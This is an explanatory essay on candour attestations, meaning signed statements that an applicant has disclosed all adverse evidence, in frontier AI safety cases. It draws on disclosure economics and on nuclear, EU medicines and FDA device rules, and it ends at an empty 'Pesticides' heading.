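# Candour attestations in safety cases and how regulators can verify them

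## What is a candour attestation, and what would it add to a safety case?

A candour attestation is a signed statement by a named person that a company has disclosed all the information that could undermine its own submission to a regulator. Here the submission is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have long written safety cases, and since 2024 researchers and governments have been adapting the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, chooses which evidence to include in the case, and a candour attestation is one possible remedy for that.

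### How a safety case works

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Elsewhere in energy, and in petrochemicals and transport, assurance mostly meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move away from relying on rules to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. Under a safety-case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the applicant shows, using whatever methods suit the system, that it has met the goal. The regulator treats the system as unsafe until the applicant's argument convinces it otherwise.

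Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch for an AI model, the objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. The evidence includes the developer's own evaluation reports and a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The scope specifies who may use the model and with what safeguards. The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board of directors or a regulator makes the decision, though sometimes a regulator does both the review and the deciding.

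The definition of a safety case that Feakins and colleagues take from the safety literature calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". It is reasonable to ask an applicant to be compelling. Barristers also write to persuade, but they face an opponent who usually has a right to see the documents. A regulator reading a safety case has no opposing party to point out what the applicant left out. The applicant ran the tests, keeps the logs and knows how many tests there were.

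Buhl and colleagues count flexibility among the method's main benefits, but it makes this dependence worse. A regulator that prescribes twelve tests and receives eleven results can see that one is missing, but when the applicant chooses its own tests, nothing in the submission shows that a result has been left out.

AI developers may depend on selection of evidence more heavily than older industries do. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify a system after it has been built, and treat it as safe because the developer cannot find anything wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, in which testing is one step among many. If that criticism is right, a withheld result does more damage in an AI safety case than in an aviation one, because the argument "we looked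 and found nothing" is false, not just weaker, if the developer did find something.

Some people doubt the value of safety cases even when applicants write them honestly. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do, and that critics say they give false assurance. Feakins and colleagues use an older phrase, "paper safety", for a case written to confirm a decision already made. One proposed remedy, which they attribute to an influential paper by Clymer and colleagues, is for reviewers to read a "risk case" (an argument that the system is dangerous) alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of this idea, noting that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. Whoever wrote the risk case would still need the applicant's test results.

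### Four duties that people confuse

Someone who says that an applicant must be honest with its regulator may have any of four duties in mind:

1. The duty not to state falsehoods. Every statement in the filing must be true.
2. The duty to be complete. The filing must contain everything the regulator asked for.
3. The duty to volunteer adverse information. The applicant must hand over any result, incident, doubt or internal dissent that weakens its claim, whether or not the regulator thought to ask.
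4. The duty to update. The applicant must correct or add to the filing when new information appears after submission.

For licensing purposes, a duty of candour is a legal duty to volunteer relevant information, including information that harms one's own case. Avoiding false statements is not enough to satisfy it.

For example, suppose a developer wants approval to release a model, and its safety case rests on the claim that its safeguards stop users from extracting instructions for making a pathogen. The developer runs ten red-team exercises, each with a different method of attack. The safeguards hold in eight, but the attackers get the instructions in the other two. The developer submits accurate reports on the eight exercises in which the safeguards held, cites them in its safety case, and leaves out the other two.

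Nothing in the filing is false, provided the developer wrote "the exercises reported here" and never "all our exercises". Whether the filing is complete depends on the regulator's form. Two tests are missing if the form calls for every test the applicant has run, but the filing is complete if the form calls only for test evidence in support of the application. Either way, the developer has failed to volunteer adverse information. The duty to update does not yet apply, but it would if one of the eight attacks succeeded on a second attempt a month after filing. This is plausible because models change after release. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling, and calls for a new safety case once those gains have used up the allowance.

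Omitting the two failures changes what a careful reader can infer. If the exercises are a random sample of attack methods, safeguards that hold in eight out of eight could still, at 95% confidence, fail against as many as 31% of methods. With two failures in ten, the failure rate could be as high as 51%. Even this comparison is too favourable to the developer, which claimed that the safeguards stop attackers. Two known ways past them refute that claim, however many other methods fail.

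Submitting the eight reports looks more like "paltering" than a lie of omission, since the developer puts them forward as its test evidence and can expect the regulator to generalise from them. The behavioural scientist Todd Rogers drew this distinction in remarks to the Los Angeles Times (2016). A lie of omission is a passive failure to disclose something the other side does not know, while paltering is the active use of true statements to mislead. His example is a used-car seller who says that he drove the car yesterday in ten-below cold and that it ran well, though he knows it has been in the repair shop twice. Rogers also remarked that chances to lie by omission do not come up all that often in a negotiation. However, they come up constantly for someone who writes the whole document on which the other side will decide.

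Laws against false statements can fail to cover misleading omissions. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer answered truthfully that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months, but he left out that he had once had a personal account too. The US Supreme Court held that a true answer is not perjury even if it misleads the listener, as López (2023) explains in *The Whole Truth?*. López discusses a proposal by Robbins to extend the federal perjury statute to misleading and incomplete testimony, which Robbins thinks would discourage sophisticated defendants from evading it. A regulator with only a rule like the one in *Bronston* could do nothing about the eight reports.

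### The five parts of an attestation

A candour attestation has to specify five things: who signs it, what it covers, what the signatory is responsible for knowing, the date up to which it applies, and what happens if it is false. An error in any one of them can let the two failed exercises through.

It matters who signs. A chief executive who has never heard of the two exercises may be able to sign without lying. The head of testing could not do so as easily, but may lack the authority to make the company disclose anything, and may be the person the company would find it most convenient to blame.

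*What the statement covers* matters at least as much. "The information in this submission is accurate" covers only the eight reports submitted. "The applicant has disclosed every result that could undermine this submission" also covers the two left out, provided they are material, meaning important enough that the applicant must disclose them. The developer's staff may persuade themselves that the two successful attacks were unrealistic and therefore immaterial. The drafter also has to decide whether the statement covers tests that contractors ran and doubts that no one tested, such as an engineer's memo arguing that the exercises were too easy.

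The *knowledge standard* determines whether the signatory answers for what she knew, what a reasonable inquiry would have shown her, or everything the company held. If she answers only for what she knew, she is protected when she doesn't know about a problem, so her colleagues have a reason not to tell her. If she answers for what a reasonable inquiry would have shown, she has to ask the testing team. If she answers for everything the company held, she guarantees the contents of files she has never opened, and a careful person might well refuse to sign.

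*The date up to which the statement applies* also matters. If the developer signs on a Monday and the two attacks succeed that Thursday, the signatory has said nothing false, and the regulator may never hear of the attacks unless the applicant also has a duty to update the statement. A team that expects bad news could even sign before it arrives.

The consequence of a false statement may fall on the company, the signatory, or both. The regulator might refuse or withdraw approval, impose a fine, or refer the matter for prosecution. If neither the attestation nor general law provides for any of these, the signature is only a formality.

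### Other British duties of candour

British readers will have met the phrase "duty of candour" in other settings, where it means something related but different.

In public law, the duty of candour binds public authorities whose decisions people challenge in court. An authority must help the court reach the correct result rather than try to win at all costs. Lord Donaldson, then one of England's most senior judges, said in a 1986 case against Lancashire County Council that public servants should be willing "to explain fully what has occurred and why". He reasoned partly that the authority starts out with most of the relevant information, as does an applicant with a safety case.

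In health care, providers owe the duty of candour to patients. Regulations made in 2014 require providers in England to tell and support patients when an incident in their care has caused, or could have caused, moderate or severe harm or death. Courts can fine providers that fail to comply. The government first meant to limit the duty to severe harm because it feared overloading hospitals with paperwork. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, estimated that there were about 11,000 severe incidents a year and up to 100,000 serious ones. The dispute was over which incidents were material enough to disclose, and anyone drafting an attestation for AI would have to settle a similar question.

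The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would create a broader statutory duty. Campaigners call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 crush at a Sheffield football ground that killed 97 people. According to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, public authorities and officials would have to act with candour, transparency and frankness in inquiries and investigations, the duty would be backed by criminal liability, and misleading the public would become an offence. The duty would also bind some private firms, including those contracted directly by a public authority to provide services. The government's example is a company whose defective software harms members of the public, as in the Post Office Horizon affair, in which prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software to convict innocent sub-postmasters. The duty could presumably also apply to a developer that had sold an AI system to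 a government department.

The Bill had not become law by 26 November 2026, when UK Parliament's page for the *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* was last updated. The page gives a Lords text of 21 October as the current version. MPs approved the Bill in July 2026, after delays that *Duty of candour* (Markson, 2026) attributes to disagreement over how it should apply to the intelligence services. It reached the House of Lords on 16 July (Ministry of Justice, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2026). Peers debated it at second reading on 1 September, when Alton pressed ministers on legal representation for bereaved families (*The Hillsborough Bill*, 2026). The law firm Weightmans, in *Hillsborough Law*, expected Royal Assent in late 2026 or early 2027.

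All these duties apply after something has gone wrong, or at least after someone has complained, so the court, the patient or the inquiry already knows there is an event to explain. But when an applicant seeks approval for a new system, there may have been no accident yet, and the regulator may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

### What a signature could change

Suppose the regulator in the invented case learns, a year later, of the two failed exercises. Without an attestation, she has to argue about what eight accurate reports implied and what her own form required. A well-drafted attestation would give her a dated false statement from a named person instead of an omission, and a prosecutor could pursue that statement even under the narrow rule in *Bronston*. It would also make explicit an assumption the safety case already depended on, that the evidence the applicant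 cited fairly represents the evidence it held.

The attestation gives the regulator no information about the model. A false attestation reads exactly like a true one until somebody finds the missing reports, and a manager willing to hide two failures may also be willing to sign. It is plausible that requiring a signature makes omissions less likely, but this is a conjecture about behaviour. People may be less willing to lie under their own names than to omit things in a company's name, and a signatory who will answer for the statement has a reason to ask her colleagues what they left out.

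The claim to test is that signing an attestation makes people less likely to withhold information, or makes withholding easier to punish. Signing might give a prosecutor the statement she needs without changing anyone's conduct, or it might prompt conscientious people to search harder even under a regulator that never punishes anyone. Experiments can show whether people disclose more when they sign. Whether punishment becomes easier depends on how often anyone discovers omissions and on the attestation's exact wording.

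## Why would an applicant withhold information, and what does its silence tell the regulator?

An applicant has a reason to withhold a bad result if it expects to do better by not disclosing it. How much it gains depends on what the regulator infers from its silence. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly by modelling sellers who know more than buyers about a product's quality. Their reasoning applies to licensing with few changes, since an applicant wants approval much as a seller wants a high price.

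### Why silence should give an applicant away

The early models surprisingly implied that a regulator may not need a duty of candour at all. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) gives the example of a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He may say as much or as little as he likes, but he cannot lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he does best to state the true number.

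Economists call this "unravelling", and it is easier to see with many applicants. Suppose a hundred developers have all run the same test of their safeguards, with scores from 1 to 100. If they all keep quiet, the regulator can only treat each of them as average, with a score of about 50. Developers with higher scores lose by this, so they publish. The regulator then knows that anyone still silent scored 50 or less, and lowers her estimate for them to about 25. That gives everyone who scored between 26 and 50 a reason to publish. This repeats until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

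If a regulator understands applicants' incentives, each applicant gets the assessment that full disclosure would have earned it. Milgrom (1981) proved this in *Good News and Bad News* for what he called persuasion games, and one of his examples was a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. An applicant can always disclose everything, so none will accept a worse assessment than full disclosure would earn. If x is the applicant's evidence, r(x) is what it reports and θ is the quality of its system, then E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x. A regulator who understands applicants' incentives is right on average, so both sides of the inequality have the same mean, E[θ]. She could overrate some applicants only by underrating others, which the inequality rules out. The two sides are therefore equal for every applicant.

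Grossman asked what laws requiring sellers to make particular disclosures would add to laws against lying. If buyers reason like the ones in his example, disclosure laws add nothing. By the same logic, a regulator would need only the narrow rule in *Bronston*, which punishes false statements but not misleading omissions.

If a developer ran ten red-team exercises and submitted only the eight successes, such a regulator would assume that the other two had gone badly, provided she knew that there had been ten. The omission would then gain the developer nothing. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's evidence, like any regulator with a small staff. The seller reports as many of the most favourable pieces as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that every other piece is no better than the worst one she has seen. This is a sensible rule for reading a safety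 case, but the regulator can apply it only if she knows how many pieces there are.

### When the regulator cannot tell whether bad news exists

Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is very nearly a candour attestation. Unravelling is therefore guaranteed only where the regulator can already check what an attestation would assert. Milgrom suggested that someone might instead treat the number of pieces of evidence as random and impossible to check, but he did not pursue the idea.

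Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) gives a plain version of the model that grew out of this work. Before a sale, the seller may or may not receive an estimate of what his asset is worth. If he has one, he can reveal it truthfully or keep it to himself. If he has none, he cannot prove that. Buyers who hear nothing have to allow for both possibilities, so they offer a price between the value of an average asset and the value of a bad one. A seller with a poor estimate says nothing because this price is higher than the one disclosing it would bring. A seller with a good estimate discloses it, so unravelling starts as before but stops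 partway.

The same thing happens when everyone knows that the seller has run a test but the test is sometimes inconclusive. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller who knows his product is poor stays silent, and buyers cannot tell him apart from a seller whose test was inconclusive. *Test Design* gives the more familiar example of a student who submits a paper to a journal. She will tell employers if the journal asks her to revise and resubmit, but if it rejects the paper she may keep quiet, and employers will not know whether she ever submitted it.

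AI developers are in much the same position as the student. Nothing inherent in red-teaming determines when an exercise should end or how many a developer should run. Some exercises stop because the money runs out or the software breaks. A developer that found two ways past its safeguards and deleted the records can submit the same documents as one that found none.

An applicant's later disclosures can reveal that it withheld information earlier. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider managers who stay silent until investors learn of bad news from someone else, and who then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared. Investors can infer that the managers had the information all along. Likewise, a developer that releases a finished study of a weakness the day after a leak about it probably had the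 study already, but a regulator can draw this inference only after a leak.

### What silence is worth in numbers

Suppose that one in five systems submitted to a regulator is unsafe. Developers test their systems before filing, and the test gives a bad result for 60% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones. (These figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 systems, 200 are unsafe, and 120 of these get a bad result. The other 800 are safe, but 40 of them also get a bad result.

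A bad result that a developer discloses is easy to interpret, since 120 of the 160 come from unsafe systems and the chance of danger is 75%. A filing that mentions no bad result is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how often developers withhold them. If developers disclose every bad result, 840 filings mention none, and 80 of those systems are unsafe, so the regulator should put the chance of danger at 9.5%. If developers disclose none, all 1,000 filings mention no bad result, and the chance stays at 20%, her estimate before reading the filing. If developers withhold a quarter of bad results, another 30 unsafe systems and 10 safe ones have filings that mention none, so 110 of 880 are unsafe, or 12.5%.

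If developers withhold a share w of bad results, the chance of danger when a developer reports no bad results is (80 + 120w) / (840 + 160w).

| Share of bad results withheld | Filings with no bad result | Unsafe systems among them | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 840 | 80 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 856 | 92 | 10.7% |
| 25% | 880 | 110 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 920 | 140 | 15.2% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |

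An attestation helps the regulator only if it reduces the share of bad results that developers withhold. If developers sign and keep hiding a quarter of their bad results, she should still estimate a 12.5% chance that a system with no reported bad result is unsafe, however strongly the attestation is worded. If signing reduces the hidden share to a tenth, her estimate falls to 10.7% and she catches 18 more unsafe systems. No attestation can bring the estimate below 9.5%, because the test misses 80 unsafe systems and their developers have no bad results to disclose.

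Small differences like these can decide whether anyone gets approval. Suppose the regulator will approve a system only if the chance that it is dangerous is 10% or less. With full candour, she can approve all 840 silent filings. If she believes that developers hide a quarter of their bad results, she has to refuse all 840, including 760 safe systems whose developers hid nothing. On these numbers, she can approve silent filings only if she believes that developers withhold at most about 4% of their bad results. Honest developers therefore have their own reason to want an attestation that the regulator believes, because without one she may refuse their systems on account of what other developers have hidden.

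A developer that discloses a bad result faces an estimate of 75%, while one that hides it faces at most 20%. If nothing restrained them, all developers with bad results would therefore hide them, as in the bottom row of the table. Only conscience or the fear of getting caught can keep the share who hide them lower.

### When withholding pays

For an applicant that cares only about money, withholding information pays unless the probability of detection times the sanction is at least as large as the gain. If hiding a bad result is worth $50 million to a developer, perhaps because the product reaches the market some months earlier, and the chance of detection is 10%, the sanction has to reach $500 million. A $100 million fine would cost the developer only $10 million on average, leaving it $40 million better off.

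The sanction includes everything the developer loses when the regulator finds out, such as fines, returned profits and lost approval. "Detection" means that somebody finds the omission and proves it, and that the regulator then acts. If 10% of omissions come to light but the regulator can prove only half of those, the sanction has to rise to $1 billion, which is more than many companies could pay. An attestation that raised the chance of proof from 50% to 100% would halve the sanction needed for deterrence.

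Naming a signatory also changes the calculation because she may have much less to gain than the company. An early release might earn the company $50 million and the manager who signs a $200,000 bonus. At the same 10% chance of detection, a personal loss she values at $2 million would be enough to deter her. The company could weaken the deterrent effect of a fine by promising to cover it, but this would not work for a prison sentence.

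Deterrence is weakest for developers who think their bad result is a false alarm. They expect no accident to expose it, so they may put the chance of detection close to zero, and then no sanction a regulator could realistically impose would outweigh the gain from withholding the result. In the example, a quarter of bad results are false alarms, so developers who reason this way will be wrong three times out of four.

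Dye's later work reaches the same deterrence condition. In Dye's model, a seller caught hiding an estimate pays damages equal to some multiple of what the buyer overpaid. If the probability of detection times the multiple is below 1, the seller decides exactly as he would if he ignored the damages. With a 10% chance of detection, the multiple must reach 10, which again gives $500 million. Below that point, a bigger penalty does not make a seller who thinks only of his expected profit disclose more often, and it can make him disclose less. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, finds that the seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught goes up, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset that comes with no information, which makes silence more attractive.

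The harmful part of this result probably does not carry over directly, because a fine paid to the Treasury does not compensate a regulator for approving a dangerous system. However, something similar could happen if the regulator believes that a stiff penalty has frightened every applicant into candour. She would then interpret silence more favourably, so an applicant would gain more by hiding a bad result and signing a false attestation.

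In securities cases, penalties may fall well short of what would deter withholding. Dye notes that investors who win damages from companies that withheld information usually recover far less than they lost. If damages were the only penalty and were smaller than the company's gain, the company would profit from withholding even if it were certain to be caught.

Grossman proposed a different remedy, a warranty, for claims that buyers cannot check. A used-car dealer may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but he can promise to pay if it breaks down. If the promise covers the buyer's whole loss, the buyer need not care about quality, and a dealer who offers less reveals that his car is worse. An attestation backed by a penalty is a kind of warranty on the file. But the regulator may never discover that a test report is missing, whereas a car's owner will notice a breakdown.

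### Does a duty to disclose discourage testing?

The main theoretical objection to a duty of candour is that a company can comply with it by not testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) argues that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Where disclosure is voluntary and testing is cheap, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding the result. A seller who has not tested cannot prove it and is treated the same way, so he may as well test. Once the law requires sellers to disclose whatever they find, buyers can believe a seller who says he has no results, so a seller who prefers not to know can skip testing and honestly say so. A trusted candour attestation would have the same side effect, because the regulator would believe an applicant that said it had no results.

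Shavell (1994) studied sellers' incentives to become informed, and Polinsky and Shavell (2012) apply the point to product risks. They argue that disclosure requirements, and liability for failing to disclose, reduce a firm's incentive to learn about risks through research and testing. In an earlier version of the work, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) find that mandatory disclosure is clearly better for consumers if the amount of information firms hold is fixed. But firms will look for more information about risks if they may withhold what they find, and this could make voluntary disclosure better for society. The same trade-off applies if firms are liable only for negligence. If they are liable for all the harm their products cause, they have no reason to hide a risk, and the two rules have the same effect. But a developer whose AI system could do more damage than the developer could pay for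 may still have reason to hide a risk.

How much the objection matters in licensing depends on what the regulator does with an untested system. In the worked example, an untested system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the regulator would approve it at that level of risk. Under a fully effective duty of candour, a developer that runs the test has a 16% chance of a bad result that leads to refusal, and nothing to gain, so it won't test. Now suppose the regulator accepts at most a 10% chance of danger. She refuses every untested system, so a developer that wants approval has to run the test, which gives it an 84% chance of success. The objection is therefore strongest where a company may release a product unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. Under a safety-case regime, the company must instead show that the product is safe before releasing it.

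The usual reply to the objection is to add a duty to test, and Matthews and Postlewaite end by discussing whether testing laws are desirable. Refusing to approve untested systems helps, but the applicant can still choose a weak test. Suppose the developer uses a test that catches only 20% of unsafe systems instead of 60%, with the same 5% rate of false alarms. Even if the developer discloses everything, a clean result now leaves a 17.4% chance that the system is unsafe. The regulator needs to know how likely the test was to find a problem. Unless a duty to test addresses this, it will produce many tests that nobody expected systems to fail.

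Applicants also consider disclosure when they choose which tests to run. *Test Design* describes a technology firm that can build a minimal prototype, which will almost certainly yield a result but may not reveal much, or attempt a more complicated one that could reveal more. If complicated tests often go unfinished, they also give an applicant an innocent explanation for reporting nothing. A regulator could ask applicants to declare each test before they start it, so that she can see when a test has no reported result.

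*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) adds enforcement to the analysis. A firm decides how much to invest in learning about its product and what to report, and it risks a fine if inspectors catch it concealing something. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also reduces research. A University of Nottingham summary (2019) adds that the best policy may leave some information hidden, and that the best fine may be below the maximum, even though the maximum would let the regulator spend less on inspections. This complicates the $500 million answer, because a sanction large enough to stop a developer from hiding a result may also stop it from doing the research that would reveal one.

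The force of this argument depends on why companies test. The firms in these economic models learn about a product to sell it, but AI developers also test to build, and a company that stopped measuring its AI models would soon have worse ones. A duty of candour is unlikely to discourage that kind of testing. It is more likely to discourage tests with no commercial use, such as a search for rare and dangerous forms of misuse. A regulator can make some of those tests compulsory, but cannot require a test that nobody there has thought of. A strict duty of candour gives a manager a reason to refuse when an engineer wants to try an unusual new way of breaking the model.

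## How do duties of candour work in licensing and approval?

Regulators of nuclear plants, medicines, pesticides, aircraft and several other industries already require applicants to disclose information that harms their own case. An AI regulator that wanted a candour attestation could borrow much of the wording from these regimes. They differ on all five parts of an attestation, from who signs to what happens if the statement is false. In most of them, the law imposes the duty to disclose directly, and nobody has to sign a separate statement about omissions.

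### Nuclear plants

The American nuclear duty of candour goes back to a case involving a geological fault in Virginia, where the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) wanted to build four reactors at North Anna. The Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975) counts 12 false statements that company officials made to the regulator between 1968 and 1973. A licensing board within the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fined VEPCO $60,000 and imposed an order on its officials, the most severe penalties in the board's 13-year history.

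Appeals reduced the fine but made the law stricter. In *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a $32,500 penalty for seven false statements. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC revoke a licence for "any material false statement" in an application. Both sides agreed that the company believed its statements, and nobody claimed it meant to deceive. The court nevertheless accepted the NRC's view that a company can be liable without knowing a statement is false. It also accepted that "silence regarding issues of major importance to licensing decisions" can count as a false statement.

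Three of the charges concerned omissions. According to the NRC's later account, circulated by its secretary (Chilk, 1987, *Staff Requirements*), VEPCO twice failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at hearings on its construction permits, and it failed to hand over reports by its own geology consultant.

The NRC treated information as material if a reasonable member of its staff should consider it in doing his job. The fault did not stop the plant, because an appeal board ruled in a separate proceeding that the site was stable and that VEPCO could build and run the reactors there without undue risk to the public. If the test had been whether the information would have changed the decision, VEPCO could have argued that it left out nothing material. Under the NRC's test, the applicant has to report a fault and the regulator decides what it means. The developer in the invented example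 would have to disclose its two failed red-team exercises and argue openly that they were unrealistic.

VEPCO was not liable on two charges that concerned a consultant's opinion, because the consultant sincerely held the opinion and had investigated adequately. The court added that the NRC might well treat an insincere opinion, or a false statement disguised as an opinion, differently. An applicant could therefore break the rule through an honest mistake of fact, but not through an honest expert judgement that proved wrong.

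The North Anna Environmental Coalition, a campaign group that joined the case, argued in court that so mild a penalty was an abuse of the NRC's discretion. It later claimed that only its own efforts had made the fault public. The Coalition also asked the court to consider a Justice Department memorandum that recommended against prosecuting VEPCO. The court refused, on the grounds that the NRC had never had the document and that it was irrelevant to the appeal.

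In 1987 the NRC narrowed its use of the phrase "material false statement", which it had applied for a decade to innocent errors as well as lies. In the notice that Chilk circulated, the NRC acknowledged that most people took the phrase as an accusation of lying, and it was concerned that they might withhold information for fear of the label. A few commenters argued that a frightening label would make companies report more promptly. The NRC kept the label for egregious cases and moved the ordinary duty of candour into a new rule.

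That rule is 10 CFR 50.9, set out in the NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987). It contains two duties with different knowledge standards:

- Paragraph (a) requires information that an applicant gives the NRC, and records that the law requires it to keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Its wording makes no exception for an applicant that did not know of the error.
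- Paragraph (b) requires an applicant to notify the NRC within two working days of information that it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety or for national security. An applicant breaches this paragraph only if it had itself identified the information as significant.

Many commenters opposed paragraph (b) altogether. Some thought "significant" too vague and predicted that cautious companies would flood the NRC with reports. The NRC replied that companies would not have to guess what its staff would consider material, since the test was what the company itself had recognised. The NRC could also use objective signs to establish whether a company had recognised a problem. This test makes the rule easier to follow, but managers may prefer not to decide whether a problem is significant. If an engineer writes a worrying memo and no one with authority decides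 that it is significant, the company has a defence.

In the invented example, filing only the eight favourable reports would breach paragraph (a), because the filing would be incomplete in a way that any reviewer would care about. If an attack succeeded a month after filing, paragraph (b) would apply, and the developer would have two working days to report it after identifying the result as significant.

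The Atomic Energy Act requires applicants to sign their applications, and applicants for reactor licences must do so under oath or affirmation. They swear to the content of the filing but do not separately certify that they have left nothing out. A companion rule from the NRC (1998) exposes individuals to enforcement if they deliberately submit information that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in a material respect.

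The NRC can respond to violations with notices, fines, and orders that modify, suspend or revoke a licence. Under the 1987 policy, the severity of a violation depends on both the fault and the effect. An omission ranks as severe if an official made it through careless disregard. An innocent omission also ranks as severe if the full facts would probably have led the NRC to act. A company that promptly corrects an error before the NRC relies on the information or asks about it normally faces no enforcement, which gives signatories a good reason to report mistakes quickly.

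The nuclear duty does not reach everyone whose work the NRC relies on. Reactor vendors submit "topical reports" on individual safety subjects, and several plants can then cite the same report. James Lieberman, a former director of the NRC's enforcement office, petitioned in 2013 to bring such submissions under the duty. The NRC's *Requirement To Submit Complete and Accurate Information* (2015) acknowledged that his concerns had merit, but the commissioners voted 3–1 to end the rulemaking, which the NRC announced in September 2019. *NRC Terminates Rulemaking on Regulatory Application Accuracy* (Schneidmiller, 2019) reports that the NRC had found only one case in which a topical report contained safety-significant bad information that existing rules did not address. Commissioner Annie Caputo trusted the staff's review to catch errors. Jeff Baran, who voted against ending the rulemaking, called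 the gap a "regulatory loophole".

Knowing of only one case is weak evidence that omissions are rare, because a reviewer who can catch an inaccurate figure may have no way to notice a missing study. The same gap could arise in AI if a duty applied to the developer but not to the contractor that ran its red-team exercises.

The duty carries over into Part 53, the United States' newest reactor licensing rules. The eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (from a continuously updated online version of federal regulations) gave nearly the same wording in June 2026, and the duty there also covers applicants for approval of a reactor design. Other nuclear disclosure rules have become narrower. The NRC is rewriting its regulations under a 2025 executive order, and the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule for contested licensing hearings that excludes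 nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications from what the parties must disclose. That rule covers disclosure between litigants and does not replace the duty to the regulator, but it leaves opponents of a plant with less material in which to find an omission.

### Medicines and medical devices

European medicines law states the duty to volunteer adverse information most plainly. Annex I to Directive 2001/83/EC requires a company applying to market a medicine to include all information relevant to the medicine's evaluation, "whether favourable or unfavourable to the product". This includes details of any incomplete or abandoned test or trial of the medicine, and of completed trials for uses the application does not cover.

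Because the rule covers abandoned trials, an applicant cannot keep a trial out of the file by stopping it when it goes badly. An equivalent rule for AI would cover a red-team exercise that a developer cut short after the attackers began to succeed.

The European application form also comes close to a candour attestation. The signatory confirms on the applicant's behalf that the dossier contains "all existing data which are relevant" to the medicine's quality, safety and efficacy, "as appropriate". Those last two words leave some room for argument. The form does not limit the confirmation to what the signatory personally knows.

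After approval, Article 23 of the directive requires the company to promptly report any new information that might affect the balance of benefits and risks. This includes positive and negative trial results, even for unapproved uses. Authorities can suspend or revoke an authorisation if details in the application were incorrect. For medicines that the EU authorises centrally, the European Commission can also fine a company up to 5% of its annual EU turnover for breaches such as submitting an incomplete application. This cap has an advantage over a fixed sum because it grows with the company.

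The European Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in April 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. The 2001 wording governs applications until member states have written a new directive into national law.

American medical device law relies more on a signed statement. A company that wants to sell a device similar to one already on the market sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a premarket notification. Under 21 CFR 807.87, the notification must include a statement that the submitter believes, to the best of his or her knowledge, that everything submitted is "truthful and accurate and that no material fact has been omitted". FDA guidance expects a responsible person at the company to sign, not an outside consultant.

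This statement would cover the two failed exercises, since they are material facts, but its knowledge standard is weak. "Believes" and "to the best of his or her knowledge" both protect a signatory whose colleagues never told her about the failures, and the wording does not require her to ask.

Some devices in class III, the highest-risk category, need a second certificate, which does require the signatory to look for problems. Under 21 CFR 807.94, the signatory gives a name and position and certifies having conducted "a reasonable search of all information known or otherwise available" about safety or effectiveness problems with that type of device. The signatory also certifies that, to the best of his or her knowledge, the attached summary of the problems and their causes is complete and accurate.

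The class III certificate covers the type of device, so a manufacturer must report problems with its competitors' products. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a summary of known ways to defeat the kind of safeguard it uses, including methods that other companies discovered. However, the certificate does not require applicants to search their own unpublished tests. A drafter could combine the two statements by extending the certificate's duty to search to everything the first statement covers.

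Both statements apply as of the day of signing. Once a device is on sale, separate rules require the manufacturer to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A false statement can lead to prosecution under the general federal law against knowingly lying to the government, which carries up to five years in prison. If the FDA finds a pattern of untrue statements, it can also stop reviewing a company's applications until it is satisfied that the data are reliable. For a company with several products under review, that delay may cost more than a fine.

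### Pesticides

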